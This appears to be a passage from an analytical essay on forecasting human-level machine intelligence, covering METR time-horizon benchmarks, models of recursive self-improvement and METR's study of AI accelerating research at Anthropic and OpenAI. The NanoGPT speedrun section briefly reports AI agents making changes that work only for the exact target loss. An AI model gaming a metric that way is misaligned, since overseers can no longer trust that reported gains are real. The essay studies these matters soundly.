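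In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more harshly that because the tasks are unrealistic and the human testers were a small, biased group, we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Marcus objects mainly to the 50% standard in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, because he thinks it ignores the reliability needed for real work. He also notes that Claude Mythos Preview, which looked extraordinary on METR's graph in May 2026, was close to the existing trend on the ECI.

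METR's staff concede much of this. Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that he did not know whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He agrees that some jobs need success rates above 98%, but says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied, nearly error-free tasks at each length. He defends the long-run slope because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so doubling or halving one model's horizon barely changes the trend.

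This defence is persuasive for the trend since 2019 but weaker for the recent acceleration, which relies on fewer models and longer tasks. Kwa relays his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings. If METR has consistently misjudged their length, it could also have misjudged the acceleration in 2025. The choice of doubling time matters more than any one model's score. The time horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and would need 3.8 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours. It would get there by about the start of 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or by spring 2028 at the older pace of seven months. A twofold error in the starting point would move either date by only one doubling time.

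The same tasks may not yield better data. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task collection as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

### Benchmarks and work inside the laboratories

Naam calculates from figures OpenAI and Google published about their own research that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate is already more favorable to the models than the company's own, because Naam allowed for unclear instructions and broken tools. Extrapolations from the ECI to METR's scale give horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

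Some of that gap arises because METR times capable people who are new to the task, while a laboratory's estimates reflect experts who know the code. Naam mentions that an expert may be as much as ten times faster. At that ratio, OpenAI's 16 minutes would be 160 minutes by METR's method, and the gap would shrink from 33-fold to about 3-fold. The benchmark figure is also calculated, not measured, using the rule of five ECI points per doubling, so an error of 10 points would change it fourfold.

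Naam also found that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, which a difference in clocks cannot explain. Four months is a short period, and researchers may give their models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate. But if the difference in growth persists, benchmark trends overstate the pace of progress as well as its level. That would be a much bigger problem for HLMI forecasts, because a constant gap only delays a given level of ability by a fixed number of doublings.

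METR's own results on the level of ability point in the same direction as Naam's. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program did. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Kwa also cites an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming. A task's price should track the hours it takes, but it had no relation to whether the model succeeded, and Kwa says he still does not know why.

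Kwa also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI takes over. Suppose a researcher has to step in ten times during a project, for six minutes each time. A better model might need help only five times, but with harder problems that take ten minutes each. The researcher's time would then fall by only 17%, from 60 minutes to 50.

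## When AI systems speed up AI research

In a scaling experiment, people choose every budget in advance, and no model in the series helps build the next one. But developers now use each generation of AI to help build its successor. A better model can write code, find more efficient training methods and earn money for more chips, all of which increase the inputs to the next model. This is the largest difference between a scaling curve and the development of high-level machine intelligence. The curve doesn't show how fast its inputs will grow once AI helps supply them.

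### Three possible doubling times

A simple model of this feedback needs two numbers. When AI ability doubles, research becomes s times faster because AI does more of the work. The next doubling also takes d times as much research, because people and AI have already used the easier ideas. Together these give

next doubling time = last doubling time × d / s

Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months and that s is always 2. The table shows how many months pass before AI reaches each level of ability.

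| Ability, start = 1 | d = 3 (doubling times lengthen) | d = 2 (they stay equal) | d = 1 (they halve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| 8 | 57 | 36 | 21 |
| 16 | 98 | 48 | 22.5 |
| 32 | 158 | 60 | 23.3 |
| 1,024 | 1,360 | 120 | just under 24 |

With d = 3, AI speeds up research at every step, yet a thousandfold gain takes 113 years. With d = 2, the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancel out, so growth is exponential. With d = 1, the thousandfold gain takes two years. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would occur within 24 months, so some limit it omits, such as the time needed to train a model or build a chip factory, would have to slow progress before then.

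The same scaling law is compatible with all three cases. Suppose that a hundredfold increase in effective compute takes two years, roughly Ord's rate, and halves the reducible loss. If AI then makes each further hundredfold increase take half as long as the one before, the reducible loss falls to an eighth of its starting value in three and a half years instead of six. Every model would still lie on the original curve of loss against effective compute.

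### The chain reaction and the human researchers

Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in which the reaction dies out at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows without limit at 1.001. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar factor for AI research:

R = χ × a / σ

In the ratio R = χa/σ, a is how much a small gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that reaches the next generation of models, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 20%, half of this is lost to failed experiments and slow reviews, and further progress becomes 8% harder. R is 0.5 × 20 / 8 = 1.25, so each improvement leads to a larger one. If progress instead becomes 12.5% harder, R is 0.8 and each improvement leads to a smaller one.

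Crossing the threshold would be much less dramatic in AI research than in a reactor. Ten thousand generations of neutrons can pass in minutes, but one generation of AI models takes months. With an R of 1.001 and three generations a year, the effect of an improvement would take more than 200 years to double. Burtsev shows that even with extra chips or researchers, the effect cannot grow by more than a factor of R per development cycle. Explosive growth therefore requires an R well above 1 or much shorter cycles. At an R of 1.5, the effect could grow at most 3.4-fold a year with three cycles, or 11-fold with six.

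A company could also cross the threshold of R = 1 without anyone noticing, because growth just above it looks like ordinary progress. Rapid progress doesn't show that R is above 1, since a bigger budget can also produce it. Several companies can be above the threshold together when each is below it alone. For example, if two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and 0.4 from copying the other's, their combined R is 1.1.

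Christiano's view starts from another difference between AI and reactors. A reactor just below the threshold produces almost nothing, whereas human researchers are already improving AI quickly. He therefore expects AI to overtake people as the main source of progress only when it is about as productive as they are. If people contribute 100 units of progress a year, and AI contributes 5 units in the first year and doubles its contribution annually, total progress in the first six years is 105, 110, 120, 140, 180 and 260 units. AI overtakes people in the sixth year, but by the fifth the field is already moving 80% faster than it would with people alone.

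The example gives people several years of warning because it treats research as a sum of separate contributions. If research is instead a chain of steps and people still have to do one of them, they limit the pace until a model learns that step. The crossover could then come suddenly.

### Davidson's model and METR's

Tom Davidson's 2023 model calculates effective compute by multiplying spending, the computing power a dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms. Davidson assumes that AI can take over each kind of work once the effective compute used in training reaches a threshold for that work. Some of that work is research on chips and algorithms. As AI takes over more of this research, effective compute grows faster and AI reaches the remaining thresholds sooner.

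Davidson's central guess was that going from AI that can do 20% of economically valuable work to AI that can do all of it would require about 10,000 times as much effective compute. At the twelvefold annual growth that Ord's figures imply, this would take 3.7 years even without feedback, not much longer than the three years in Davidson's forecast. But the loss curve provides no direct evidence for the factor of 10,000. If the true factor were a million, the same growth would take 5.6 years.

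A newer model, from nine economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham, avoids guessing how much compute HLMI requires. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. In their rough calibration, the feedback loop has three steps:

1. A gain of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) raises research effort by some percentage, which is the main unknown.
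2. In the long run, 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. This estimate comes from both having grown about threefold a year.
3. Making algorithms 1% more efficient raises capability by about 0.065 points.

For one point to lead to at least one more, the percentage in the first step has to be at least about 15, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1. If it is lower, growth slows and doubling times lengthen unless people keep adding inputs, while if it is higher, growth accelerates and doubling times shrink even without added inputs.

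Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company's best model in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported being about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Each one-point gain would then lead to a further gain of about 0.6 points, which would lead to about a third of a point, so the effect would die out.

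This puts the loop below the threshold, but not by a reliable margin. The same paper mentions an estimate that algorithms, including post-training, have been getting ten times more efficient each year instead of three. If research effort still tripled annually, 1% more effort would make algorithms 2.1% more efficient, and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough for acceleration to sustain itself. The threshold could also be higher. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may be growing faster than threefold a year. In that case, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and says it cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

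A loop above the threshold may not stay there. Suppose two parts of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times more efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times more efficient, and no further improvement to that part can raise the overall gain above 2 times. The paper calls such temporary accelerations growth spurts. It also distinguishes the ability to improve algorithms from the broader abilities that affect the economy. AI progress in optimising code and solving mathematics problems could accelerate rapidly while progress on work that a program can't check remained slow. HLMI would then be further away than the acceleration suggested.

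### METR's study of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed study so far of this feedback inside a company. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined internal benchmark scores, training records and staff surveys at Anthropic, and held about 15 interviews. According to the findings that Zvi quotes, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

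This result is stronger when unreleased models are included. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then kept improving at the old rate.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

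If AI provided 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributed 0.72 of the current pace of 1.9, and everything else contributed 1.18. AI was then contributing about 60% as much as everything else, which is close to Christiano's crossover point but short of it. This division is artificial, however, because METR found that AI was mostly assisting people rather than working independently.

The 80% is much less well supported than the 1.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the figure. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic later went through the same change as OpenAI, whose scores sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when AI could do little research. Epoch AI links the general acceleration to reasoning models.

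METR accepts that other causes probably contributed heavily to the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI's contribution has grown since. A further acceleration in 2027, without a comparable new training method, would support METR's explanation.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects on their own work. Those using its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports and probably too high. Even if they are accurate, research as a whole doesn't become 12 times as productive, because experiments also need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share is the right weight for human work, research effort grows by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about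 2.3, which is much closer to METR's result.

The same weighting matters for the 15% threshold. Doubling each person's productivity again would raise total research effort by 26%. The loop would have been above the threshold only if the internal model had scored less than two points higher than Mythos 5. Without the weighting, the lead could have been just under five points. Estimates of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration therefore depend on how much research still relies on things other than labour.

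### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, working without human help, completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

These figures describe the tasks that researchers chose to give their agents, and OpenAI warns that the mix may have changed. Suppose an agent completes 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks grow from a fifth of the total to half, its success rate rises from 24% to 45% even though the agent has not improved. A change in the mix could also hide improvement, since researchers may give harder work to an agent they have come to trust. Giving old and new agents the same tasks would separate improvement from a change in the mix.

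Success also varies by type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models and 25% of coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

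If a researcher divided the day equally among the first four kinds of work, and checking the results took no time, agents with these success rates would save about half the day. If agents became perfect at the two kinds they already do well, the remaining work would fall only from 49% of the day to 37%. Further gains would then have to come from the work that agents do badly.

Choosing research ideas is one such weakness. According to a Russian-language news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Some pretraining researchers had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important suggestions.

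According to the report, the agents' working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Yet OpenAI's own version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the field from late 2024. This increase is much smaller than the near doubling at Anthropic.

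The earlier period in Anthropic's comparison began in March 2024, before reasoning models, whereas the one in Epoch AI's began after OpenAI had introduced them. This gives some support to the idea that reasoning models caused part of Anthropic's acceleration. But OpenAI's agents did most of their additional work after May 2026, and much of the effect of that work may not appear in finished models until 2027.

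### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a more controlled test, because people and AI try to improve the same program and anyone can measure the result. In the experiment where the best models gained 1% to 1.5%, METR (2026) started each agent from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds, and gave it 32 GPUs. The agents could run unlimited tests, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR then reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times, because random variation in timing can look like progress.

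The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Those accepted gains were equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. He described the agents' changes as mostly "fiddling with knobs", and would have rejected some that worked only for this exact target, such as freezing part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. But he liked one of GPT-5.5's ideas. The agent had measured how long each training step took, found that loading the data was slowing training down, and rewrote the data-loading code.

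An agent's early gains are a poor guide to what it would achieve with more money. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that can pick only the lower apples on a tree. It may pick these at a lower cost than a person, but once they are gone, running it for longer achieves nothing, while a better model can reach higher apples. If this is right, companies gain more from improving an agent than from running more copies of it, and the speed of the feedback loop depends on how quickly new models arrive.

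METR's data on human contributors give more support to the possibility of rapid growth. METR used interviews and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record to calculate that people had spent about 1,650 hours on the contest. Each further 1% improvement took roughly the same number of hours as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the doubling model, this corresponds to d = 1, where any increase in research speed shortens the next doubling time. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of hours are very uncertain.

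Other results suggest that newer agents are improving quickly. In an earlier analysis, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by originality. Four credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none of those four was among the deeper ideas. Two months after the last of these records, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) described a two-week experiment on a version of the contest in which only the optimiser and certain settings could change. After the agents completed about 10,000 training runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human result of 2,990.

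A later comparison by Prime Intellect, an AI company, measured how much of the gap between a starting program and the human record each model closed. Opus 4.8 closed 39%, Opus 5 54% and Fable 5 82%. That is fast improvement across a few models, but matching known human work is easier than going beyond it. The contest also covers only one small part of AI development, where a test takes minutes and the goal is to improve a single number.

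### Whether compute will hold research back

Even a brilliant researcher may have to wait for an experiment to finish. If AI makes research labour abundant but companies cannot add chips as quickly, the effect on progress depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Economists often describe this with the formula

research effort = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A larger ρ means one input can replace the other more easily. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and AI increases labour 100-fold while compute stays fixed. With a ρ of 0.5, research effort rises about 30-fold. As ρ approaches 0 it rises tenfold, and with a ρ of −1 it doesn't quite double. Someone who expects AI to replace all human researchers could therefore expect either an explosion or a modest acceleration, depending on ρ.

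Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how far research labour can substitute for compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in one version of their analysis, but complements in another, which assumed that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. The disagreement is partly about scaling laws. Researchers can do a great deal with fixed compute if they can test an idea on small models and trust the forecast for large ones, but not if the best ideas help only at large scale.

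OpenAI's researchers seem to value compute somewhat more than colleagues. When OpenAI asked 101 of them what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents, the median answers were 40% of their team or 30% of their compute, so losing 30% of the compute seemed about as bad to them as losing 40% of the people. But researchers who already have good agents might miss colleagues less than they used to, and we can't tell from a survey about small changes what a hundredfold increase in labour would do.

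METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, experiments, data or ideas that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. Its researchers said their understanding had changed several times as they received more information, and Anthropic redacted their analysis of individual bottlenecks. One contributor to the speedrun told METR that ideas were scarcer than compute, but compute should matter least for a model that trains in under two minutes. Local opposition to data centres could limit the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

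In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. That progress is good evidence that AI can reason about hard technical problems, but weaker evidence about how much the need for large experiments would slow AI research, because a mathematician can check a proof without running one.

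Later that month Ege Erdil, who helped correct the Chinchilla formula, gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. The two forecasts differ less than their dates do, because matching the best AI researchers is a narrower achievement than automating all work. If compute or data limits automation in the rest of the economy, AI could match those researchers by 2028 and still take until 2040 to automate everything else.
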